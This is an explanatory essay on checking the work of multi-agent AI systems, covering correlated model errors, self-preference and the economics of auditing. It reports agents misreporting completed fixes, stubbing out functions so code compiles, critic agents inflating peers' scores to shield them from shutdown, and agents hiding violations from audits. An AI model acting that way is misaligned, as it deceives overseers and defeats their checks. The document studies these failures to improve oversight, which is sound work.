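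Xu and colleagues had good reasons for each rule by itself. A missing verdict should not let an unchecked proof through, and requiring unanimity guards against a careless checker. The system could have kept both safeguards by recording "could not judge" separately and repeating the failed call or alerting a person.

Requiring all checkers to approve a result means rejecting more correct results, even when every call works. If three checkers made errors independently, each at the rates measured on the retail tasks, requiring all three to approve would reduce the share of wrong results accepted from 39% to 6%, but increase the share of correct results rejected from 17% to 43%. The reduction in wrong results accepted would be smaller if the checkers tended to make the same mistakes.

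Requiring more than one approval mattered here. The Gemini checker approved three attempts that the GPT checker rejected, all claiming that the limit was 2/3. Gemini described one of them as resolving the open problem. A system that relied on Gemini alone would have announced a solution three times. No expert has judged those attempts, and the problem remains open. Xu and colleagues didn't test whether asking Gemini twice would have produced the same disagreement, so the study doesn't show whether the benefit came from using a different model or just from checking a second time.

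Of the 93 lemmas that entered the library, 24 came from critiques of rejected arguments. One stated that if p = 1/2 − p/6, then p = 3/7. The algebra is right, but the equation came from the rejected argument, and a later prover could mistake the result for progress on the problem. Of the 1,469 answers provers received from the library, 174 cited at least one of these 24 lemmas. Xu and colleagues did not measure whether this misled any prover. The other 69 lemmas came from proof attempts that nobody had approved either, but they were at least claims that those attempts had made.

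Another safeguard, a limit on how deeply provers could start further provers, failed just as silently. The limit was supposed to be five levels, but one run reached 108.

### Ten fixes an agent declared complete

Checking an agent's report is a different job from checking its work, as Lei and Lei (2026), in *PASS Is a Claim, Not an Observation*, found on a live platform with 19 agents. A coordinating agent announced repairs to the platform's software and declared that they had passed. From 179 announcements, Lei and Lei extracted ten claims about specific code changes and tested each against three criteria:

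- Seven of the ten files had a modification time at or after the announcement.
- Six contained the promised protective code in the file the agent had named.
- Eight announcements gave enough detail for another agent to look for the fix.

The first criterion is a poor test, because an agent that makes a repair and then announces it would fail it. The second is more useful, but its four failures don't show that four repairs were missing. In two, the code was in a different file from the one named. In a third, it was in a file with the right name, but the search didn't cover that directory. In the fourth, Lei and Lei later found the expected text in the named file and could not reproduce their verdict, so the re-check may have been wrong.

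The study is therefore better evidence that the agent misreported where its repairs were than that it failed to make them. The misreporting still matters to any agent that acts on the announcements. The authors operate the coordinating agent themselves and checked only ten claims. They also inspected the code without running it, so even the six successes don't show that the repairs worked.

### What fixed rules corrected

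The pilot by Afoud and Wu, in which fixed rules made eight of nine corrections, is also small. It asked five questions twice, and the second round repeated the first exactly. For each question, a small language model had to find four linked facts in 20 paragraphs, most of them misleading. Without checks, the agent answered none of the questions, because it kept searching until it reached a limit. With fixed rules and no separate planning step, it answered four of the five questions (eight of ten attempts) and declined the other.

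The rules tested whether an answer existed, was of the right type and contained no tool errors. They rejected 24 outputs, and eight of those rejections led to a different answer that passed. Model judges rejected three outputs and corrected one. In that case, the agent had submitted a blank placeholder as its answer. Afoud and Wu later wrote three lines of code that catch the same mistake.

The version with rules also blocked repeats of an identical search. That alone might have prevented the endless searching, so the pilot can't show how much of the improvement came from checking. A model that judged plans didn't help. It rejected all five it saw, often because they didn't guarantee what a search would find, which no plan could do.

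Such rules can pass a wrong answer when none of them compares the steps with one another. In one failure, the agent had to name the son of the Italian navigator who explored the eastern coast of a certain continent for England. It had to identify the continent from a man's birthplace, which it found correctly. It then named the wrong navigator, used that name in the next step and arrived at James Cook. Every step passed because each answer was a real name of the right type from a real paragraph.

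### How often missing or wrong checks are to blame

*Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri, Pan and colleagues, 2025) introduced the first widely used classification of failures in multi-agent systems, based on records from seven systems. Of the failures labelled, 8.2% were missing or incomplete checks, 9.1% were incorrect checks, and 6.2% were cases of stopping too early, which the paper puts in the same category. Many of the systems had a checking agent, but its checks were superficial.

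In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) examined 95 failed runs of long tasks. They labelled 44 runs as having missing or incomplete checking and 44 as having incorrect checking, and some runs may have had both labels. Runs received 2.9 labels on average, so these two made up roughly a third of all labels, compared with 17% in the earlier study by Cemri and colleagues. The gap doesn't show that checking has got worse, because the samples differ and the later study used a language model to assign labels without comparing them with human labels.

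In 68 of the 95 runs, the record contained something a checker could have seen that contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only seven. In one run, a checking agent noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the mistaken belief. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) calls this "detection without consequence" and lists it separately from a failure to check.

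Technical errors distorted these records too, because failed calls were recorded as agents' judgements, as in the proof search. In 25 of 58 runs of one system, a content filter blocked the orchestrator, and the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The people who first labelled those runs blamed an agent other than the orchestrator in 21 of the 25.

Discussion among agents doesn't reliably replace a check. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) classified 3,211 failed debates between agents, most of which ran on small open models. The agents failed to recover from a mistake in 94.9% of these debates and made a faulty group decision in 83.4%. But 91.2% of a sample of 500 successful debates also contained an error, so the main difference was whether the group corrected it. Groups kept to a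 wrong reading of the question in 60% of failed debates and 8% of successful ones.

Pitre and colleagues found that going from three agents to seven did not significantly reduce failures. Letting agents look up documents cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6% to 36.4%. They did not isolate missing checks as a cause of the failures, but their results suggest that a group benefits more from new evidence than from more opinions about the evidence it already has.

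### Designs that reduced errors

A checker that runs the work, or inspects what it changed, gets evidence that the producing agent's account can't provide. In one retail task, Claude Opus 4.8 carried out a product exchange while writing its checker, and the checker then accepted all nine correct solutions. In a different set-up, the same model relied on an exchange it had never managed to run, and its checker accepted none of them. Both checkers rejected all eight wrong solutions.

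*VeriCUA* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on agents that operate phones and desktop computers. Its checker looks at the screen and also opens files and databases, because edited text can appear on screen without having been saved. When an agent reports that it has finished, the checker investigates the claim. Across three test environments, the checker accepted 5% to 14% of failed attempts, while a model that judged the record in one pass accepted 15% to 28%. The checker rejected about 80% of false reports of completion.

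Part of that improvement came from letting the checker decline to judge. It fails an attempt only if it has two separate pieces of evidence against a requirement, and it abstains if the evidence is inconclusive. It reached a verdict on 70% to 82% of attempts, and 89% to 95% of those verdicts were correct. Someone still has to review the remaining attempts. When Sun and colleagues counted abstentions as rejections, the checker accepted only 60% of correct attempts with scientific software, while simple generated scripts accepted 72.5%. Abstaining is therefore useful only if the system handles abstentions differently from failures.

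The third measure is to test the checker on known right and wrong outcomes before relying on it. Ning and colleagues did this for 44 pairings of a checking program with an agent's run. The system delivered the right result from both of its saved starting points in 32 of the 33 cases where the program had judged every test outcome correctly, and in one of the 11 where the program had made any error. Three programs that had passed every test under the original conditions failed once the conditions changed, so an old test result isn't enough to justify relying on a checker.

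A checker that rejects everything would fail a test on even one correct answer. Such checkers cause most of the false rejections in VerifierBench. But an agent that writes a checker for a new task usually has no confirmed solution to test it on. The freight company can create test cases by having an engineer translate one billing file in two different styles and plant a fault in a third copy. Running the checker on all three would cost $0.75, plus the engineer's time, and the company could repeat the test whenever the billing rules change.

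## Whether the checking agent makes the same mistakes

A checker's measured error rates may not hold for every agent whose work it checks. A checker that catches 80% of wrong files overall may catch far fewer of the files its own model tends to get wrong. This may have happened in the Bun rewrite, where instances of Claude both wrote and reviewed the code.

### Accuracy and independence

Two agents make independent errors if knowing that one has failed on a case doesn't change how likely the other is to fail on it. Independence is separate from accuracy, so even two highly accurate agents can make all the same mistakes.

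If the agents' error rates are p₁ and p₂, the chance that both fail on the same case is:

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

The correlation between the two agents' errors, ρ (rho), is 0 if the errors are independent and 1 if the agents fail on exactly the same cases. If each agent fails on 10% of cases, both fail on 1% of cases when their errors are independent, but on 5.5% when ρ is 0.5.

Suppose a producing agent gets 100 of 1,000 files wrong, and a checking agent gives the wrong verdict on 100 of the 1,000.

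| | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.5 | Correlation 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong files accepted | 10 of 100 | 55 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Right files rejected | 90 of 900 | 45 of 900 | 0 of 900 |
| Correct verdicts | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Chance that an accepted file is right | 98.8% | 94.0% | 90.0% |

The checkers in all three columns are 90% accurate, so a principal who compares them by accuracy alone can't tell them apart. The checker in the last column adds nothing because it accepts everything.

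Two agents' failures can be correlated just because some cases are harder than others. If neither agent fails on the easy half of the cases and each independently fails on 20% of the hard half, both fail on 2% of all cases. Their overall failure rates of 10% would predict only 1% if all cases were equally hard. The resulting correlation is about 0.11. A much higher correlation suggests that the agents share something more than hard cases.

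### What shared errors do to a vote

Voting can replace a separate checker. Several agents do the same task, and the system accepts the most common answer. *The Six Sigma Agent* (Patel, Surendira and colleagues, 2026) proposes doing this for every small step of a job. The name comes from a manufacturing standard that allows 3.4 defects per million. If each agent is wrong 5% of the time and errors are independent, a majority of five is wrong 0.12% of the time, and a majority of 13 about once in a million. The paper reports that its system, which starts with five votes and adds up to eight more when the agents disagree, achieved exactly 3.4 errors per million. Measuring such a low rate directly would take millions of steps with known answers.

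Their paper also has a formula for correlated errors:

(1 − ρ) × (error rate of an independent vote) + ρ × (error rate of one agent)

The reported correlation is 0.42 for repeated runs of one model and 0.08 for models from different families. With these figures, the formula gives results that differ greatly from the main claim.

| Number of votes | Independent errors | Correlation 0.08 | Correlation 0.42 |
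|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 0.51% | 2.2% |
| 13 | 0.0001% | 0.40% | 2.1% |

Even at a correlation of 0.08, a 13-agent vote makes about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the claimed rate. Going from five votes to 13 hardly helps, because extra votes can't remove an error that every agent makes. The formula assumes that the agents either all fail together or fail independently, and other patterns of shared error would give other figures. Patel and colleagues say that their system could tolerate a correlation of about 0.99, but under their formula, 13 votes meet the standard only if the correlation is no higher than about 0.00005. They acknowledge that voting can't correct a bias that all the agents share.

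If the errors of n voters have an average correlation of ρ, their votes are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent votes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. Adding more similarly correlated models could raise this to at most about 2.6.

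The majority vote of the nine models was right 72% of the time. Independent voters with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time, even allowing for some questions being harder. Giving better models more weight, or combining votes in other established ways, closed at most 11% of that gap. All nine models were wrong on 51 questions, whereas fewer than one such question would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% expected under independence. The best single model did about as well as the panel on these questions and better on two other sets. Kohli counted the majority view of 100 people as the right answer. Those people often disagreed, so some of the models' errors may have been reasonable readings.

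### Whether better models share more errors

Two accurate models agree often even if their errors are independent. If each is right 90% of the time, they are both right on 81% of questions and both wrong on 1%, so they match on 82% by chance. A measure called error consistency corrects for this:

(observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Two such models that match on 91% of questions score (0.91 − 0.82) ÷ 0.18, or 0.5.

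*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) refined this measure by counting two different wrong answers as a disagreement and by using the probability that each model gives to every option, instead of only its top choice. A score of 0 still means that two models agree no more often than independent models with the same accuracies would. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy on multiple-choice questions, then compared each model with those in its group from other developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. Similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

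Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared the wrong answers of 71 models. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices would have matched 33% of the time. Models from the same company agreed more often, as did accurate models from different companies.

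Newer models show the same pattern. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models pick the better of two responses in 400 cases with known answers. GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91% to 93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. They made errors together 7.7 times as often as independent models would have, and their three votes were worth 1.4 independent ones. Five small open models were less accurate, at 66% on average, but their errors were less correlated, at 0.20. Adjusting for the difficulty of the cases barely changed the correlation between the leading models.

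Mistakes in the answer key could account for some of these shared errors. Two perfect models graded against a faulty key would appear to fail on exactly the same questions, and the better the models, the larger the share of their apparent errors that comes from the key. When Hossain and colleagues reversed up to 10% of the reference answers, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that result is for their panel of ten small judge models, which made many real errors. The leading models each made only about 30 errors in 400 cases, so a few bad labels would matter more for them.

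Results differ on how similar models' errors are. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found a correlation of only 0.12 between the deviations of Claude and Gemini, the two best models it tested, on 62 tasks, while the weaker models averaged 0.90. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 among three models from different developers when they forecast future events. But forecasters who give similar odds will make similar errors when an unlikely event happens, even if none of them reasoned badly. In *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers*, Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026) asked models to select sentences from texts. Agreement rose from 0.056 between two models from 2024 to 0.178 between two from 2026, but this measures similar choices, not shared errors.

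The combined evidence makes it a poor default to assume that leading models make errors independently of each other, but it doesn't provide a single error correlation that a principal can apply to every task.

### Shared training and shared tasks

Models can share errors because they learned from similar material. *Three Ceilings* (2026) cites research that points to overlapping training text, training on other models' outputs and similar alignment methods. The causes are hard to separate. Goel and colleagues note that they found a correlation, not a cause. Hossain and colleagues found that small models' errors became slightly less correlated after some further training on people's preferences.

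A difficult task can also lead agents with different backgrounds to make the same mistake. In a 1986 experiment, 27 programmers independently wrote a missile-defence program from the same specification, and the programs often failed on the same inputs. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, using agents that were built on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages. They ran the 48 versions that passed an initial screening on a million random inputs. At least two versions failed on 429 of these inputs, compared with about 115 expected if failures had been independent. In 87 of the 158 pairs of faulty versions from different agent products, both versions failed on exactly the same inputs.

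Many of the agents made the same geometric mistake. To decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, they used the circle that passes through all three points, which can be larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Other failures came from an ambiguity in the specification about how to measure angles. A checker that shared no training with the producing agent could still fail in either way.

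Voting still reduced the average number of failures, from 387 for one version to 131 for a majority of three. But more than half of all failures came from a single version that failed 10,469 times, and two good versions could easily outvote it. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs, about the same number as many of the faulty versions did alone.

### Checkers that favour their own kind of answer

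A checker may also favour its own work, a tendency called self-preference. This comes partly from shared errors, because a judge that gets a question wrong will mark the same wrong answer as correct when another model gives it. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same company, and understated the accuracy of stronger ones.

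Goel and colleagues found that using a different model doesn't necessarily avoid the problem, because judges favour any model whose mistakes resemble theirs. Qwen2.5-72B judged the smaller Qwen2.5-7B to be right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%, even though the smaller Qwen scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama scored 51%. All nine judges still favoured similar models after Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy.

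Hiding the author's name doesn't remove self-preference either. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested models on questions about medical images without telling the checker which model had written each answer. Every checker was more likely to accept its own wrong answers than other models', after allowing for how readily it accepted answers in general and how convincing each model's errors were. *Three Ceilings* cites a finding that self-preference persists even under objective marking criteria, and that using several judges reduces but doesn't eliminate it.

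### The producing agent's explanation

One agent's explanation can lead another to accept an error it would otherwise have caught. Suppose a subagent rounds fuel surcharges individually before adding them up, while the old billing program rounded only the total. A checker may notice the difference on its own, then read the subagent's comment that the amounts are "equivalent to the nearest cent" and accept the file.

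Krishnan (2026), in *Who Audits the Auditors?*, tested this in 150 borderline cases involving purchases, access to restricted systems and the approval of AI models for release. One agent made a decision with some supporting evidence, but not enough to satisfy the written policy. An auditing agent then gave a private first verdict. In most versions of the test, the first agent could reply before the auditor gave its final verdict. In 12% of cases, the auditor first objected but later changed its verdict to "compliant", often with caveats, despite receiving no new evidence.

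The auditor wrongly approved none of the 25 cases in which the first agent couldn't reply, but that is a small comparison group. If the true rate were 12% with or without a reply, 25 cases would still produce no wrong approvals about 4% of the time. Reminding the auditor to stay independent and not to accept confidence or polish as evidence cut the rate of wrong approvals from 12% to 4%. The remaining failures were all approvals of AI models, mostly in cases where the first agent could see the auditor's full reasoning and address its exact objection.

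### Leniency towards a colleague

A checker can also recognise a fault and pass the work anyway. Potter and colleagues (2026) found in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* that critic agents inflated the scores of other agents that would be shut down if they scored badly. Dawn Song, who led the research, told Fortune that the instructions didn't mention protecting another agent (*AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models*, 2026). A replication later in 2026 found that critics were similarly lenient when grading a human employee who might be fired. In both studies, critics tended to be more lenient towards colleagues they had worked well with.

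Leniency therefore doesn't depend on the critic seeing the other agent as one of its own kind, and a more capable checker wouldn't necessarily be stricter. It may help to hide from the checker who did the work, how well the two agents have worked together and what a rejection would lead to, since it needs none of this to review a billing file.

### Using a different model

*When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) makes the best case for using a checker from another model family. The study tested 37 open models on nine sets of problems and measured how much a checker could improve a producer's accuracy if the producer kept trying until the checker accepted an answer. The improvement was smallest when a model checked itself and largest when it checked a model from another family. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept wrong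 answers from themselves or from other models in their family. Self-checking may have added little because newer reasoning models already check their work as they write. Qwen3 did this in 96% of its answers, compared with 1% to 2% for Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts written by Claude Opus 4.6. One review by Opus 4.6 in a new session plus one by another company's model found 56.7% of the errors, while two reviews by Opus 4.6 found 42.7%. But the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by GPT-5.4, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. Reviews by Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheaper model, were no better than those by Opus 4.6. Song also discarded one run whose findings mostly appeared word for word in the script that recorded them, and could not verify the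 other same-model reviews.

A checking agent from a different company doesn't necessarily make different errors. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, leading models from different companies had an average error correlation of 0.42, about the same as the 0.40 between three Gemini models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which labelled products for online shops, found a larger difference, with 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026), an auditor from another family shared just as many errors as one from the same family. The most useful pairing in that study combined a large and a small model, one reluctant to give a verdict and one decisive. In the proof search described earlier, GPT rejected attempts that Gemini had approved, but Gemini didn't check them a second time, so the result doesn't show whether using a different family helped.

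Weaker models can be more independent, but their votes are less accurate. In Hossain and colleagues' tests, the correlation between leading and small open models was only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the number of effective votes, from 1.9 to 3.8, but raised the majority's accuracy only from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok reached 93.3% by themselves.

Whether a second checker is worth its price can depend on the correlation between the two checkers' misses. Suppose 12 of the freight company's 40 files are wrong, and each checker misses 20% of wrong files. The first check accepts an average of 30.4 files, of which 2.4 are wrong, and checking those 30.4 again costs $7.60. If the checkers' misses are independent, the second check catches an average of 1.92 wrong files, worth $12.00 after subtracting the cost of rewriting them. At a correlation of 0.5, it catches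 0.96, worth $6.00, which is less than the check costs, so the company should not buy it. Using a model from another developer may also require a new contract and permission to send the company's code to another provider.

### Withholding the explanation

Sumner left the producing agent's reasoning out of the instructions for Bun's reviewers, which takes almost no effort. The benefit is uncertain when both agents use the same model. Song found that a review in a new session scored only 1.5 percentage points higher than one in the session that had produced the work, on a measure that combines errors found and false alarms. The difference was not statistically significant.

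Withholding too much from the checker can cause false rejections. The checker still needs the specification, because it can't tell whether an unusual rounding rule is a mistake unless it knows what the company asked for. An explanation may also contain a good argument that the checker missed. As a compromise, Krishnan suggests that an auditor that objects because a requirement lacks evidence may approve only after receiving that evidence or stating why the requirement doesn't apply. Krishnan notes a drawback: a sound new argument from the same facts may not count as evidence.

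The freight company could have the checker record a verdict before it sees any explanation, then send a person every file where the checker changes its verdict without new evidence. If the checker objects to four of the 40 files and then drops one objection without new evidence, the person reads one file.

### Evidence from outside the models

*VeriHarness* (2026) argues that an agent can usefully check work by its own model, partly because it can use tools such as compilers and databases, which aren't subject to a language model's misunderstandings. The producing agent may have had the same tools, but the checker can use them to look up or recalculate one doubtful claim. It can also compare several attempts and investigate where they differ. This agrees with Pitre and colleagues' finding that groups of agents failed less when they could look up documents.

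Tools help less when the checker decides what the right result is. If it also wrongly assumes that the program should round every surcharge, it will write a test that expects the wrong total, and the faulty program will pass. The company can avoid this by running the old and new programs on the same past invoices and comparing the bills, because the expected results then come from the old program. Someone has to keep the old system running and assemble the invoices, and the comparison covers only situations that occur in those invoices.

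### Planting errors

Planted faults, like the one in the freight company's test files, are useful for comparing checkers. But *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) argues that only the producing agent's own mistakes can reveal blind spots it shares with the checker. An engineer will plant faults that people think of, and a checker may catch all of those while missing the mistakes its own model tends to make.

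Real mistakes take more work to collect than planted ones. If the producing agent gets 10% of its outputs wrong, someone has to judge about 500 outputs to find 50 mistakes. Even then, if a checker misses 15 of the 50, its true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 43%. Planting 50 faults avoids the 500 judgements, so it makes sense to use planted faults to rule out poor checkers and real mistakes to choose among the rest.

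Faults discovered after delivery are an easy source of real mistakes. Sumner could test several other models on the 19 faults that survived Bun's review. The comparison would favour the other models, because the set would include every known fault that Claude missed and none that it caught. To correct for this, Sumner would have to add faults that Claude's reviewers found during the rewrite and run Claude on the whole set again.

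## Why a checking agent would check honestly, and what can be proved without trust

A checking agent with a low error rate is worthless if it approves files without reading them. The company that runs the agent usually pays for its compute, so the company saves money by using a cheaper model or skipping the check. A customer who sees only "accepted" can't tell whether it did either. Agents that produce the work have a similar choice between doing a job properly and handing in something that looks finished. Economists try to make such cheating unprofitable, while cryptographers look for evidence of the work that customers can check themselves.

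### The inspection game

In an inspection game, one player decides whether to cheat and the other decides whether to look. Suppose the operator of a translating agent gains $2 per file by skipping the hard parts. The freight company audits a random share of files, an audit exposes a bad file 80% of the time, and the operator then pays $50. Cheating doesn't pay as long as:

audit probability × detection probability × penalty ≥ gain from cheating

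Auditing 5% of files makes the expected penalty 0.05 × 0.8 × $50 = $2, so the company needs to audit only two of its 40 files. With a penalty of $10 it would have to audit ten, and with a penalty below $2.50 even auditing all 40 would not be enough.

Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, trace this reasoning to Gary Becker's 1968 model of crime, in which offenders weigh the gain from an offence against the chance and severity of punishment. Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, apply it to a principal that announces its audit rates in advance, such as a benefits office checking claims. In one of their examples, a low claim pays 1, a high claim pays 2, and the penalty for a false high claim is 4. If the office audits exactly a quarter of high claims, lying and honesty pay the same. Das and colleagues assume that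 agents then do whatever is worst for the principal, so the office has to audit slightly more than a quarter. The freight company should likewise audit slightly more than 5%.

Das and colleagues prove that higher penalties and cheaper audits never hurt the principal. Under their assumptions, adjusting audit rates in response to incoming reports has no advantage over fixing them beforehand.

### An auditor with its own incentives

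The results change when the auditor is an agent that decides for itself whether to look. In Agarwal and colleagues' model, the auditor earns a reward for each catch and pays for each audit. If the producing agent is always honest, the auditor saves money by never looking, and if the auditor never looks, the producing agent gains by cheating. The only equilibrium is a mixture in which each does both some of the time. Leaving out any extra charge for auditing honest work, and assuming that audits never miss, it is:

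share of work that is honest = (reward for a catch − cost of an audit) ÷ reward for a catch

audit rate = gain from cheating ÷ penalty

Suppose an auditor earns $5 for each catch and each audit costs it $0.25, while a worker gains $2 by cheating and faces a $50 penalty if caught. Then 5% of the work is dishonest, and the auditor audits 4% of all work. Doubling the penalty halves the audit rate to 2%, but 5% of the work is still dishonest. To reduce that to 1%, the principal has to raise the auditor's reward for a catch to $25.

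Higher penalties help in Das and colleagues' model because the principal keeps auditing at the announced rate even when there is nothing to find. The freight company can get the same benefit by having a program pick files at random, as long as neither agent can change the program.

Agarwal and colleagues also found that agents may not settle into the equilibrium during training, so they adjusted the rewards as training went on. They tested this on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with one agent writing programs and another checking them. Their method produced 52% fewer hallucinations in the code than the best alternative they tried. When they trained the writing agent without the checking agent, it learned to decline nearly every problem.

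### Violations an agent can hide

The deterrence formula treats the chance of detection as fixed. In an October 2026 working paper, *When does randomized oversight align AI agents that can conceal?*, the economists Joshua Gans and Richard Holden let the agent spend effort on lowering that chance. Market Business News reports their theoretical finding that more frequent audits deter some violations but give the remaining violators a stronger reason to hide what they did.

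Suppose the penalty is again $50, and an agent can spend $3 to cut an audit's chance of exposing it from 80% to 20%.

| | 5% of jobs audited | 20% of jobs audited |
|---|---|---|
| Expected penalty for cheating openly | $2.00 | $8.00 |
| Expected penalty plus the cost of hiding | $3.50 | $5.00 |
| Agents that still cheat | Those gaining over $2, openly | Those gaining over $5, in hiding |
| Share of violations that audits catch | 4% | 4% |

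Auditing four times as often deters every agent that would gain between $2 and $5 from a violation. But it doesn't catch a larger share of the remaining violations, which are the most profitable ones. A manager who saw the number of detected violations fall could easily conclude that the problem was almost gone.

Gans and Holden identify three conditions under which even infrequent random audits can deter every type of agent in their model. Evidence must survive attempts to hide it, the agent must not know before acting whether it will be audited, and the provider must be able to build a strong enough penalty into the agent's objective. The first condition matters because if an agent could erase all the evidence for $3, it would cheat whenever it stood to gain more than $3, regardless of the audit rate or the penalty.

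Many agents' records don't meet the first condition because the agents write the records themselves. *HANSARD* (2026), a design for keeping evidence about groups of agents, traces failures of accountability to the fact that "the record is produced by the suspects". The freight company can have separate software log its orchestrator's actions and not let the orchestrator edit the log. The more the company relies on the log, the more protection the log needs. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026) shows in a formal model that an agent gains more by tampering with evidence when the check of that evidence is more credible.

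The second condition is about secrecy. Zhu, Zuo and Sun (2026), in *Blindfold*, simulated 500 tasks with an audit rate of 20% and an agent that knew which tasks would be audited. It attempted a violation in 79.2% of the tasks, all of them unaudited, so the audits estimated a rate of zero. In general, the estimate can fall short of the true rate by up to:

(1 − audit rate) × D

D is 0 if the agent can learn nothing about the selection and 1 if it can always tell. Raising the audit rate shrinks this error but doesn't remove it. It is safer to choose the sample only after the work is final. The freight company would wait until it had all 40 files and then draw two. Zhu and colleagues also showed in a live test that a small OpenAI model, following a planted instruction, could misbehave more often than its audits indicated. They did not show that models do this without such an instruction.

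Gans and Holden also consider a task that the agent can't complete properly. Suppose completion pays $10, and the agent gets nothing if it stops or is caught cheating. Even if the company audits every job and catches 80% of cheats, cheating earns $2 on average, while stopping honestly earns nothing. Paying $3 for an honest report that the job can't be done makes honesty the better choice. In the Bun rewrite, some agents that had been told to make the code compile replaced difficult functions with empty ones, which did compile.

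### When flags outnumber reviewers

Audits can also fail because people can't keep up with them. *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring* (Jin, Sokol and Wagman, 2026) models a regulator and a firm that can redesign a violation after the regulator detects it. Below a certain level of investment, more monitoring increases the regulator's workload without reducing harm, because the firm keeps redesigning the violation and the regulator must find each new version. When people must review what an AI monitor flags, the monitor's false positives matter as much as how many violations it detects.

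Suppose agents produce 1,000 outputs, 20 of which break the rules, and a person has time to review 30 flags.

| Monitor | Flags | Violations the person finds |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 5% | 65 | 7 |
| Catches 100%, wrongly flags 5% | 69 | 9 |
| Catches 80%, wrongly flags 1% | 26 | 16 |

Perfect detection adds about one violation, whereas cutting false alarms more than doubles the number found.

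Das and colleagues' proof that cheaper audits never hurt is consistent with this. They assume a penalty so large that nobody would lie if they were certain to be audited, while Jin and colleagues limit the penalty and allow the firm to try again. An agent that may alter and resubmit rejected work is more like Jin and colleagues' firm, particularly if it loses little when its work is rejected.

A principal with a limited budget also has to choose which checks to buy. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) proposes choosing the set with the best chance that at least one check catches a fault. For two checks with detection rates s₁ and s₂, that chance is:

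1 − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)

With $0.50, an agent could buy either one review that catches 70% of errors, or a $0.25 test that catches 50% and a $0.25 review that catches 60%. The pair would catch 80% if their misses were independent, but only 60% if the test caught nothing that the review missed.

### The verifier's dilemma

Now suppose the freight company hires an outside checking service at $0.40 per verdict. An honest check costs the service $0.25 in compute, so it earns $0.15 per file by checking and $0.40 by approving files without checking them. If one file in 100 is wrong and every wrong approval comes to light, the service must lose more than $25 per wrong approval for checking to be more profitable. If one file in 1,000 is wrong, it must lose more than $250. The service therefore has less reason to check as the producing agents get better, a problem blockchain researchers call the verifier's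 dilemma.

The form of payment can make it worse. A service that is paid only for approvals loses $0.40 each time it rejects a file, on top of the cost of the check. Paying only for rejections rewards false alarms. A flat fee per verdict favours neither answer, but the service still saves money by skipping the check. In *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Krishnan argues that an auditor's independence is a property of the system around the model, not of the model. The freight company should therefore choose and pay the checking service itself instead of leaving this to the operator of the agents under review.

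### Planted errors and jackpots

TrueBit, a system for moving heavy computations off a blockchain, addresses the dilemma by making sure there is always something to find. A solver posts a result, and verifiers who find it wrong can challenge it. In the design described in *A scalable verification solution for blockchains* (2019), the system forces a solver to post a wrong answer about once in every 1,000 tasks, and a verifier who reports it wins a jackpot. Verifiers can't predict which tasks contain a forced error, so they have a reason to check all of them. For a verifier to break even:

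jackpot × rate of forced errors ≥ cost of a check

If one file in 1,000 contains a planted error, a $0.25 check needs a jackpot of $250, and a $25 check needs one of $25,000. The largest jackpot the system can pay therefore limits how complicated a computation it can secure. That error rate is also too low for a small customer, because 96% of 40-file jobs would contain no planted errors. If the freight company planted errors in two of every 40 files, a $5 jackpot would be enough for the $0.25 check. The average payout would still be $0.25 per file, but the payments would be smaller and steadier.

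*Imperfect Recall and AI delegation* analyses the same principle in an economic model. An agent that can't tell a real task from a test may behave as its principal wants in both. For a checker, this depends on the planted errors looking real. A checking service that learned to recognise them could collect every jackpot and approve the other files without reading them. Even convincing planted errors reveal little about the blind spots that the checker shares with the producing agent.

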